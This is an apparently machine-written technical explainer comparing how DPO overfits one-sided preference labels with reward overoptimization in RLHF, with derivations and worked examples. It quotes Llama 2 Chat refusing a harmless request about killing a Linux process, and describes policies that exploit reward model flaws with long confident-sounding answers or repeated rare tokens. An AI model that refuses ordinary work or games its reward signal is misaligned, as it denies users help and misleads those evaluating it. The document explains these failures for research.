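# How DPO overfits preference comparisons, and how this differs from reward overoptimization in RLHF

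## How preference comparisons train a language model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two methods for training a language model to give answers people prefer. Both come after a long first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after a shorter phase in which it learns to imitate well-written answers. Both use records in which someone compared two answers to a prompt and marked one as better. RLHF uses these records to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO leaves out the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

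*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the shorter method, DPO, which spread quickly because it is simple to run and takes little compute. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it. Either method can make answers worse when developers take the training too far. Researchers often call the damage "overfitting" or "overoptimization" in both cases, although the error enters at a different point in each method.

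### From a comparison to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked better (the chosen response) and one marked worse (the rejected response). For example, one real prompt from 2023 was "i want to know how to kill linux process", where killing a process means stopping a running program on a Linux computer. Lambert's *Over Optimization* reproduces the reply from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which refused, saying it is unethical to harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Suppose a second model tells the user to look up the program's number with the command ps and then type kill followed by that number. Almost any annotator would choose the second reply, so the dataset would gain one entry with the useful reply as chosen and the refusal as rejected. The entry would not record how much better the useful reply was, or how many people out of a hundred would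 have agreed with the choice.

Real datasets contain many thousands of these entries. The Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues used, has 170,000 dialogues that each end in such a pair. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 59,960 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset for training.

Learning from the labels requires an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every response y to a prompt x a hidden number, its reward r(x, y). The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is then the logistic function σ of the difference in rewards:

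P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 0.8, the response with the higher reward has a 69% chance, and a difference of 3 raises this to 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

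The Bradley-Terry model restricts which preferences the scores can represent. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that for any three responses A, B and C, the score differences from A to B, B to C and C back to A must sum to zero. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the model therefore implies that 88% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 75%, no set of scores fits all three percentages, even though they consistently rank A above B and B above C. A larger network does not help, because the preferences themselves don't fit the model. DPO and RLHF share this weakness, since both normally rely on Bradley-Terry.

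In RLHF the reward model is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by minimizing a logistic loss, averaged over all the pairs:

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the reward model gives the useful Linux reply 1.5 and the refusal 0.7, the difference is 0.8, the predicted probability of the recorded label is 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. With the two scores swapped, the loss would be 1.17. Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss across the comparisons. The trained network will output a score for any text, including text unlike anything the annotators compared.

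### Optimizing against the score

In its second stage, RLHF treats the language model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference policy, here π₀. The goal is to maximize

average reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The second term contains the KL divergence, a measure in nats (units of natural logarithm) of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over responses drawn from π, and it is zero when the two distributions match. The coefficient β sets the price of moving.

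In each round of training, the policy generates new responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the program subtracts the KL penalty. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then raises the probability of responses that came out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. The updated policy generates the next batch. No annotator takes part in this stage, and as training proceeds, the reward model has to score text from a policy that did not exist when people made the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues give this as a reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

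### Deriving DPO

The best possible policy for this objective has an exact formula, and DPO comes from running that formula backwards. For a single prompt, write out the KL divergence and take −β outside. The objective becomes

−β · average of [ log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) − r(x, y)/β ]

The last two terms together are minus the logarithm of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). That product is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all responses. Call its sum Z(x) and divide by it. The result is a proper distribution,

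π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and the objective turns into −β · KL(π ‖ π⋆) + β log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x). A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the optimum is π = π⋆.

The ideal policy's probability for each response is the reference policy's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The smaller β is, the faster this factor grows. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.8 multiplies the odds between two responses by e^8, or about 3,000. At β = 1, the same difference multiplies them by about 2.2.

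Nobody can use π⋆ directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But the formula can be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π⋆(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Now substitute this into the logistic loss. The loss contains only the difference between two rewards, and the chosen and rejected responses answer the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) therefore appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains involves only probabilities that a language model can compute. Putting the policy under training in the place of π⋆ gives the DPO loss:

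DPO loss = −log σ(β · margin)

margin = log [π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x)] − log [π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x)]

The margin measures how far training has shifted the odds toward the chosen response, relative to the reference policy. For a single response, β times its log-ratio is the implicit reward, which replaces the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. These constants affect neither preferences nor the optimal policy, so the change of variables loses no generality.

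Some invented numbers for the Linux pair, with β = 0.1:

| | Useful reply (chosen) | Refusal (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference policy | −30 | −28 |
| Log-probability under the trained policy | −27 | −33 |
| Log-ratio | +3 | −5 |
| Implicit reward | +0.3 | −0.5 |

The margin is 3 − (−5) = 8. Multiplying it by β gives 0.8, so the loss is 0.37, the same as for the reward model that scored the two replies 1.5 and 0.7. Before training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69.

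Suppose instead that the trained policy had log-probabilities of −34 and −40. Both replies would be less likely than at the start. The log-ratios would be −4 and −12, but the margin would still be 8 and the loss 0.37. Wills and colleagues make the general point that a policy can order every pair correctly by implicit reward while both responses become less likely, so accuracy on comparisons does not by itself show that generated answers have improved.

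Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is weighted by β times the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the rejected response is preferred. In the example, the weight falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.031 at a margin of 8. The weight keeps shrinking as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so when every recorded label favors the same response, training keeps pushing the margin wider.

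Papers differ in how they write and interpret β. Some call it τ. He and colleagues leave it out of the implicit reward, and they reverse the usual account by saying that a larger β enforces stronger updates and a smaller one ties the policy more tightly to the reference policy. Their description has some basis in the first steps of training, when the weight on each pair is proportional to β. But the usual account holds for where training ends up, because a larger β requires less movement to reach the same predicted probability. Predicting the label with 69% probability takes a margin of about 27 at β = 0.03 and under 3 at β = 0.3, the two ends of the range that He and colleagues use.

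### Overfitting and reward overoptimization

A model overfits when it fits the recorded labels more closely than the preferences behind them warrant, including accidents such as a careless click, and then does worse on new cases. The standard test is to hold some data out of training. If the model is overfitting, its results on the training data keep improving while its results on the held-out data get worse. Lambert stresses in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF that both results use the same measure on different splits of the data.

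Reward overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward, the learned score that training maximizes, keeps rising even on held-out prompts while true quality stalls or falls. Experiments use a score called the gold reward as a substitute for true quality. Lambert's examples of what the policy learns include long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and repetitions of rare tokens (word fragments) that trigger flaws in the reward model.

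*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats the effect as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure loses its value as a measure once people start aiming for it. The paper analyzes the mildest form, in which the proxy reward equals true quality plus independent noise. Choosing responses with a high proxy reward then partly means choosing responses whose noise happens to be high. If quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width, only half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true quality, but true quality still rises with the proxy. In the paper's experiments, true quality peaked and then declined. This requires errors with a more harmful structure, such as errors that are larger in the unusual responses that heavy optimization finds.

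How soon the trouble starts also depends on the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the word *overoptimization* only for the regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. They show, in a simplified model, that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the permitted KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Doubling the useful KL divergence therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from ten thousand to a hundred million.

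Overfitting and reward overoptimization can occur together in RLHF. A reward model may overfit its comparisons, and the policy may then exploit the resulting errors. The policy can also exploit a reward model that passes its held-out test, because the held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, while the policy's later responses do not.

With DPO the vocabulary gets worse, because papers use "overfitting" for at least three different things:

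- **Worse held-out preference results.** *DA-DPO* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. Its experiments train on 90% of a preference dataset and track rewards on the other 10%. This is overfitting in the textbook sense.
- **Margins that grow whatever β is.** Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, speak of overfitting when the labels drive the policy so far that the KL penalty loses its hold. This is a property of the loss and the recorded labels, and one can prove it without any held-out data.
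- **Declining answer quality.** *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes "alignment overfitting", in which pushing the rejected response's probability toward zero also suppresses its good features and leaves the model with poorer, less varied output. That runs growing margins and falling quality together.

How well a model fits preference comparisons does not always match the quality of its answers. *Zephyr* (2023) reported strong overfitting after one pass of DPO through the data, meaning perfect accuracy on the training pairs. Scores on two benchmarks of answer quality did not fall, and the best model had three passes of DPO. However, longer DPO training did lower the scores when the preceding imitation phase had run for more than one pass. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026)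 warns against using held-out loss to decide when to stop DPO, because that loss is only loosely related to the quality of the model's answers.

The term "overoptimization" doesn't transfer cleanly to DPO either, because DPO has no separate reward model to act as the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) avoids this problem by plotting the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, against its KL divergence. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues had already noticed a slight drop in their dialogue results late in training and asked whether it was an instance of reward overoptimization.

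### Why two routes to one optimum should fail differently

The derivation of DPO gives no reason to expect it to fail differently from RLHF. Reward model training and DPO minimize the same logistic loss on the same pairs. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF and DPO objectives have the same optimal policy.

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum itself gives chosen responses a higher probability than rejected ones, which depends on the reference policy. In the Linux pair, the reference policy favors the refusal by 2 nats. With β = 1, a reward difference of 0.8 shifts the balance by 0.8, so the optimal policy still favors the refusal by 1.2 nats. But given enough comparisons that follow Bradley-Terry, DPO's loss is also lowest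 at a margin of exactly 0.8, so it leads to the same policy. The two methods therefore still share an optimum when Yang and colleagues' condition fails, but that optimum disagrees with the annotators, which is a real limitation.

The difference has to arise where the proof's assumptions fail. The proof assumes that the preference probabilities are known exactly, that the comparisons cover every response the policy might give, that the networks can represent the required functions, and that training finds the true optimum. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, likewise concludes that the relative merits of the two methods depend on how expressive the models are, how much data there is and how badly the assumptions fit. Real training meets none of the proof's assumptions in full, and the two methods depend on them in different ways. DPO's loss contains the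 policy's probabilities only for the recorded responses, while RLHF's second stage uses the reward model's scores for new responses, which no annotator has compared.

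## Theory: why one-sided labels push DPO without limit

The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum assumes the preference probabilities are known. Real datasets contain individual choices, usually one per pair, so the chosen response has 100% of the recorded votes. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that when this 100% is used as the true preference probability, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it and β no longer affects where training ends.

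### The infinite reward gap

Take a pair in which everyone prefers response A to response B. Bradley-Terry then requires σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1, but the logistic function only approaches 1 as its input grows, so no finite difference in rewards is large enough. The formula for the optimal policy gives

π⋆(B) / π⋆(A) = [π₀(B) / π₀(A)] · exp(−(r(A) − r(B)) / β)

As the reward gap goes to infinity, the right-hand side goes to zero for every positive β, however large. The optimal policy therefore never gives response B, even if the reference policy gave it most of the time.

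People who compare chatbot answers often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that its labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair divided people in the same proportion, that rate would imply a split of about 84 to 16. A dataset with only one label per pair doesn't record this disagreement. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that is truly preferred 80% of the time. If there are only a few labels, all of them may favor that response, and the fitted policy then gives the other response probability zero.

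In mathematics, a one-sided label can be accurate because a correct solution should beat an incorrect one every time, so collecting more labels would not bring the frequency with which the correct solution is preferred below 1. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds that correct and incorrect solutions often share many tokens, so penalizing the incorrect solution too heavily can make the model worse overall.

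### How large the margins are

DPO predicts the recorded label with probability σ(β · margin). Solving for the margin gives

margin = log [p / (1 − p)] / β

where p is the predicted probability. The table uses β = 0.1. The last column shows the weight on the pair in each training step, β(1 − p).

| Predicted probability of the label | Margin (nats) | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.05 |
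| 0.8 | 13.9 | 0.223 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 22.0 | 0.105 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.999 | 69.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a hundred people label the same pair and 80 choose A. Each of those 80 labels widens the margin in A's favor with a weight of β(1 − p), and each of the other 20 narrows it with a weight of βp. These effects cancel at p = 0.8, a margin of 13.9 nats. With a single label, there is no opposing label to narrow the margin, so it keeps widening. It is still widening at 46 nats, where the weight is a fiftieth of its starting value.

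The margin widens more slowly as training continues. If the margin can move freely, plain gradient descent needs nearly ten times as many steps to reach a predicted probability of 99.9% as to reach 99%. Adam, the optimizer Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use in their simulations, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so shrinking gradients slow it less.

The difference between a margin of 13.9 nats and an infinite one can have little practical effect. A margin of 13.9 nats multiplies the odds in A's favor by about a million. If the reference policy produced A and B equally often, a policy that fits the true 80% preference at β = 0.1 would produce B about once in a million times, and an infinite margin would change that to never. The error is easier to see at β = 1, where the correct policy produces B 20% of the time and an infinite margin would reduce that to zero. It is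 also serious when the label favors the worse response, as one label in five does at a true preference of 80%, because DPO then widens the margin without limit in the wrong direction. Even a correct label can do harm if the extra widening changes weights that the model also uses for other responses.

A few more labels per pair help only partly. With three independent labels and a true preference of 80%, all three favor the better response with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, and the worse one with probability 0.008, so the optimal margin is still infinite in 52% of cases. Otherwise the vote splits two to one, which gives a finite margin of 6.9 nats, half the correct size and sometimes in the wrong direction. It takes 14 labels per pair to bring the chance of a unanimous vote below 5%.

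### A general objective and a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the way both methods convert preference probabilities into rewards. They write a general objective, ΨPO (Ψ-preference optimization), which maximizes

average of Ψ(p(y beats y′)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y comes from the policy being trained, y′ comes from the policy μ that supplied the comparison responses, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. RLHF and DPO correspond to Ψ(q) = log [q / (1 − q)], the log-odds. Under Bradley-Terry, applying this Ψ to the probability that y is preferred to y′ gives r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, which gives the RLHF objective.

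The log-odds function Ψ grows steeply near certainty. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 80% adds 1.39 to Ψ, and so does raising it from 99% to about 99.75%. At 100%, Ψ is infinite, so no finite KL penalty can offset it.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces the log-odds with Ψ(q) = q. The policy then maximizes its average chance of beating a response from μ, minus the usual KL penalty. A chance of winning cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always counts. The best policy follows from the same derivation as before, with the win rate in place of the reward:

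π⋆(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(p(y beats μ) / β)

The optimal margin between any two responses is therefore the difference in their win rates against μ, divided by β, so it cannot exceed 1/β.

Nobody knows these win rates, so the method needs a loss that works with recorded labels. The paper starts from the squared difference between the policy's margin and the optimal one. It then proves that, if both responses in a pair come independently from μ, a single label can stand in for the difference in win rates: 1 if the first response won, 0 if it lost. This changes the loss only by a constant. Each recorded pair enters the loss in both orders. With the chosen response first, the target for the margin m is 1/β. With the rejected response first, the target is 0. The average of (m − 1/β)² and m² is smallest halfway between the two targets, which gives

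IPO loss = (margin − 1/(2β))²

With a single label and β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5 nats. If the margin grows past that, the loss rises and training narrows it again. If a hundred people label the pair and 80 choose A, the target is 3 nats for IPO and 13.9 for DPO. Training on a single label for A therefore takes IPO 2 nats too far, while DPO keeps widening the margin without limit.

The simplest case has two responses, A and B, where A always beats B and both the reference policy and μ are uniform. A response drawn from μ is equally likely to be A or B. A wins with probability 1/2 against itself and 1 against B, so its win rate against μ is 3/4. B's is 1/4. The difference is 1/2, so the IPO policy produces A with probability σ(0.5/β), which is 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10. DPO produces A with probability 1 at all three values of β.

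*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) confirms the contrast in a more general setting. If every observed frequency is strictly between 0 and 1, varying β moves DPO's optimum between the reference policy and a policy that always gives the most preferred response. With one label per pair, which the paper notes is the case in some public datasets, DPO's optimum does not depend on the reference policy at any β. The paper shows that replacing the KL divergence with another from the same general family does not change this. IPO's optimum still moves with β.

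*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), however, argues that because IPO sets the same target for every pair, it pushes the responses too far apart when they are nearly tied and keeps them too close together when one is clearly better. IPO's optimum also depends on μ, since a response can have a high win rate merely because its competitors were weak. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses this dependence to study how the choice of responses for comparison affects the final policy. Experiments with a simulated judge test whether IPO produces better language models.

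### The simulations

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a policy with three adjustable numbers, one per response, instead of a language model. A softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. They trained the policy for 18,000 steps with Adam, using a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine pairs, and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

In the first dataset, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, once each. DPO put all the probability on A at every β tested, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as β rose. With a uniform reference policy, IPO's exact optimum follows from the win rates of A, B and C, which are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6 if each option's comparison with itself counts as half a win. At β = 0.1, A has a probability of 96%. At β = 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 45%, 32% and 23%.

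In a second simulation, one response, C, never wins. The paper reports that DPO reduced C's probability to zero at every β, while under IPO the size of the reduction depended on β. The printed dataset contains only "A beats B" and "B beats A". Neither loss depends on C's probability with only those two pairs, so the list probably omits a comparison that C lost. The conclusion still holds for any response with at least one recorded loss and no recorded win. Such responses should be common in real data, where most responses appear only once or twice.

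The four-response simulation is less convincing. The fourth response beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO chose the fourth response and DPO chose the first, which the paper attributes to the first response's 99% win rate over the second. But if all pairs are equally frequent, a complete Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate, which is 75% for the fourth response and about 50% for the first. A fully trained DPO policy should therefore also choose the fourth. The reported result probably comes from how the simulation sampled its pairs or how long it ran.

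The clearest evidence is an experiment in the paper's appendix with 1,000 equally good responses, a uniform reference policy, and 1,000 random comparisons. Because the labels are random, the policy should stay uniform. Each response appears in two comparisons on average, so roughly 23% of responses have at least one win and no losses, and another 23% have at least one loss and no wins. DPO moved probability toward responses that had won by chance and reduced the probability of some that had lost to about e^−57. Raising β barely reduced this effect. IPO also failed to recover the uniform policy at low β, but came close at higher β. In a smaller version with 100 responses and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods approached the uniform policy as the number of comparisons grew, and IPO needed only a fraction as many.

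These results show that the problem occurs when each response has its own free parameter and training runs for a long time. But in a language model, one set of weights determines the probabilities of all responses.

### The same optimum in a reward model

The argument so far applies to RLHF as well as DPO. A reward model is trained with the same logistic loss, so when a pair has a single label, only an infinite gap between the two scores minimizes the loss. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that the problem Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues analyzed for DPO applies equally to reward models.

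*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under Bradley-Terry, the first option has a 73% chance of winning that single comparison. If the third option wins instead, as it does 27% of the time, a fully fitted reward model scores it infinitely higher than the first. The policy then chooses an option with a true reward of 0, and no finite KL penalty can prevent this. The paper also proves that, for any number of comparisons above 500, there is a three-option problem of this kind in which the reward model has at least a 9% chance of exceeding the true reward's expected loss on new comparisons by an arbitrarily large amount.

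This agrees with a proof in Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' own appendix that DPO and RLHF have the same optima whenever the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimizer, even if people's actual preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. The proof uses only the fact that a reward function's Bradley-Terry loss equals the DPO loss of the policy that is optimal for that reward. The requirement that a minimizer exists excludes one-sided labels, under which both methods diverge.

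The paper's case for RLHF therefore depends on how developers train reward models in practice. According to the paper, they never fit the reward model completely. They regularize it, which discourages extreme solutions, so the resulting "underfitted" model gives finite scores. The KL penalty then works as intended when the second stage optimizes the policy against these scores. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model.

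Adding a penalty of 0.05 times the square of the reward gap to a reward model's loss for a single label makes the optimal gap 1.63 instead of infinite. The predicted probability of the label is then 84%, and the best policy at β = 0.1 has a margin of about 16 nats. The same penalty on the difference between DPO's implicit rewards would give exactly the same margin, so the benefit comes from the penalty, which developers can add with or without a reward model. Label smoothing and reward distillation, two changes to DPO that researchers have since tested, also work by giving DPO a finite target.

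Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) as evidence that developers do regularize reward models. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They averaged the normalized scores of an ensemble of networks. They also held out a share of the data for validation and penalized large weights, tuning the penalty to keep the validation loss 10% to 50% above the training loss. For some tasks they also used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

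The project also assumed a 10% chance that the human answered at random. This caps the predicted probability of any label at 95%, but the loss for a single label still falls as the reward gap grows, so the optimal gap is still infinite. The penalty on large weights does more to keep the gap finite.

These were small networks that scored video clips one or two seconds long, so they are weak evidence about reward models for language. The InstructGPT paper is more relevant. Its labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and nine responses yield 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because each response took part in up to eight separate updates. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in a single update. In a separate test, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices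 of labelers who had supplied their training data and 69.6% of the choices of other labelers. These figures are close to the rate at which labelers agree with each other, which suggests that the reward models had not just memorized their labels. But the theory concerns the size of the reward gaps, which accuracy does not measure.

Stopping training early can also protect a reward model from overfitting. Zhu and colleagues show that, when every option starts with the same reward, one step of gradient descent gives each option a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. In their three-option example, the first option would have about 731 wins and 269 losses against the second, while the third would have a single lucky win and so stay far behind the first. Only longer training lets that one comparison outweigh the other thousand. The same reasoning applies to DPO when each response has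 its own parameter, so early stopping is not an advantage of RLHF either.

An underfitted reward model may prevent infinite margins, but its ordinary errors may still lead to a worse policy. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on pairs from the Helpful and Harmless dataset, relabeled by a larger reward model whose scores they treated as the true reward. The reward models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data. The researchers kept the version with the lowest validation loss and trained a policy against it with PPO. The policy's true reward was falling within a few thousand steps.

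### What keeps DPO's margins finite

All margins can grow without limit only if the model can order every recorded pair as labeled. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention, but do not simulate, a dataset in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of scores can satisfy all three labels, and the loss is lowest when every margin is zero. Contradictory labels can also limit the margins of a language model. If a hundred nearly identical pairs have 80 labels in one direction and 20 in the other, a network that cannot distinguish the pairs must give them all the same margin. At β = 0.1, the margin that minimizes the loss is again 13.9 nats.

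The amount of pooling depends on the network's capacity and the length of training. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyze the extreme case of no pooling, in which no response appears in more than one pair and each has its own parameter. They prove that in this case every margin is infinite at the optimum, for any β. They argue that it is more realistic than it looks, because datasets have one or a few labels per pair while language models have billions of parameters. The Zephyr model supports their argument, since it reached perfect accuracy on its training pairs after a single pass. Once a model orders every pair correctly, widening all the margins together lowers the loss on every pair.

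Fisch and colleagues describe β as limiting the speed of this process without changing its end result. But real training stops after a limited number of steps, so the speed matters. With a larger β, a smaller margin gives the same predicted probability, so the weight on the pair shrinks sooner. If training stops after one pass, a larger β may therefore keep the policy closer to the reference policy, even though the theoretical optimum is the same for every β. Hu and colleagues attribute DPO's sensitivity to β in practice to implicit constraints such as early stopping, weight decay (a steady pull of the network's weights toward zero) and limited network capacity.

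These constraints affect the two methods differently. Stopping reward model training fixes a set of finite scores, and β then determines how far the second stage should move the policy. Stopping DPO fixes the policy itself, and its distance from the reference policy depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β. Hu and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF can have different optima under the same constraint, even when RLHF uses the true reward. In a test with three responses, they added the same penalty, meant to imitate weight decay, to both objectives. The two policies were practically the same without the penalty, and the difference between them grew steadily as the penalty increased.

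## Theory: what comparisons leave undetermined, and when DPO and RLHF should agree

Even with finite margins, the DPO loss does not determine what the policy will produce, because both responses in a pair can become less likely by the same factor without changing the loss. The policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so the lost probability moves to other responses, including ones that no annotator compared.

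### Many policies with the same loss

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives a minimal example. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset contains two conflicting labels, "A beats B" and "B beats A", and nothing about C. If the reference policy is uniform, the loss is lowest when the margin is zero, which means A and B are equally likely. This is true of every policy with probabilities (ε, ε, 1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.5 the policy never produces C, and at ε = 0.001 it produces C 99.8% of the time. The loss is 0.69 per label in both cases, regardless of how good C is.

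The same thing happens on a larger scale in real datasets. Let v be the vector of log-ratios log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), with one entry for every possible prompt and response. Let Q be a matrix with one row per comparison, containing +1 for the chosen response, −1 for the rejected response and 0 everywhere else. The DPO loss depends on the policy only through Qv. Q might have 60,000 rows, but it has a column for every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt already has about 10^94 possible responses of 20 tokens. Q is therefore severely rank-deficient, so a vast number of changes to v leave Qv, and hence the loss, unchanged.

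The paper proves that infinitely many optimal policies give probability to unrecorded responses if two conditions hold. First, every prompt must have at least one response outside the data, which is almost always true. Second, it must be possible to change the log-probabilities of recorded responses without changing the difference between any two that were compared. The paper describes this second condition as harder to meet and uses conflicting labels to meet it, but lowering the log-probabilities of both responses in an isolated pair by the same amount is enough. Conflicting labels matter instead because a pair whose labels all favor the same response has no finite optimal margin.

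Training need not move toward C just because policies tie. In the three-response example, the reference policy already minimizes the loss, so the full gradient is zero and does not move the policy. A single label for A over B doesn't favor C either if each response has its own adjustable number, as in a table. A gradient step then raises A's number, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. When the margin reaches 8 nats, C's probability has fallen from 33% to 1.8%. C can gain probability only if the model uses some of the same weights for different responses.

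The paper tests this with a small recurrent network that chooses one of three actions at each step, using a dataset of one preference between two action sequences. The researchers first trained the network to imitate the preferred sequence, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC, a related method that stops increasing the margin between the two sequences once it passes a threshold. With all three methods, the sequences in the dataset lost probability during training, and some sequences outside it gained substantial probability. IPO's finite target does not prevent this, because it fixes only the difference between the two sequences' log-probabilities, not the log-probabilities themselves. The experiment shows that this shift can happen without a large language model or noisy labels, but real training uses far more than one pair.

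### Whether RLHF rules out the bad solutions

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) presents a theorem that seems to favor RLHF. According to the theorem, every policy RLHF can produce from a dataset also minimizes the DPO loss, but some policies that minimize the DPO loss cannot come from RLHF. The first part follows from the derivation of DPO, since a reward model and its optimal policy have the same loss on the comparisons.

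One counterexample shows that DPO can produce an optimal policy that RLHF cannot. There are three responses, and the only comparison label marks the first as better than the second. The reference policy gives the first two responses a probability of 50% each and never produces the third. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has probability zero, so a policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 is optimal. RLHF cannot produce this policy because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by a factor, which leaves the third response at zero.

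The counterexample fails if the third response has any reference probability. Suppose the reference probabilities are 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%. At β = 0.1, a reward model that scores the third response 0.61 above the first, and the second infinitely low, leads RLHF to the same policy, (0.1, 0, 0.9). No comparison contradicts those scores. A language model's softmax gives every response a positive probability, so the counterexample's zero reference probability does not occur in practice. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) excludes policies like the counterexample's from DPO by definition, assigning them an infinitely bad objective.

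When all reference probabilities are positive and both models are fully flexible, DPO and RLHF have the same set of possible solutions. For example, in the three-response case with conflicting labels, a reward model must score A and B equally but can give C any score. As C's score varies, RLHF's optimal policy covers the whole family (ε, ε, 1 − 2ε). Any advantage for RLHF must therefore come from which of these solutions its training finds.

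RLHF has a safeguard that DPO lacks, because its second stage scores and penalizes C whenever the policy produces it. Suppose the reference policy produces C once in a million times, and all other responses have equal scores. At β = 0.1, RLHF's optimal policy can produce C more than half the time only if C's score is at least 1.38 higher than theirs. But no comparison involves C, so the reward model may give it a score that high by mistake.

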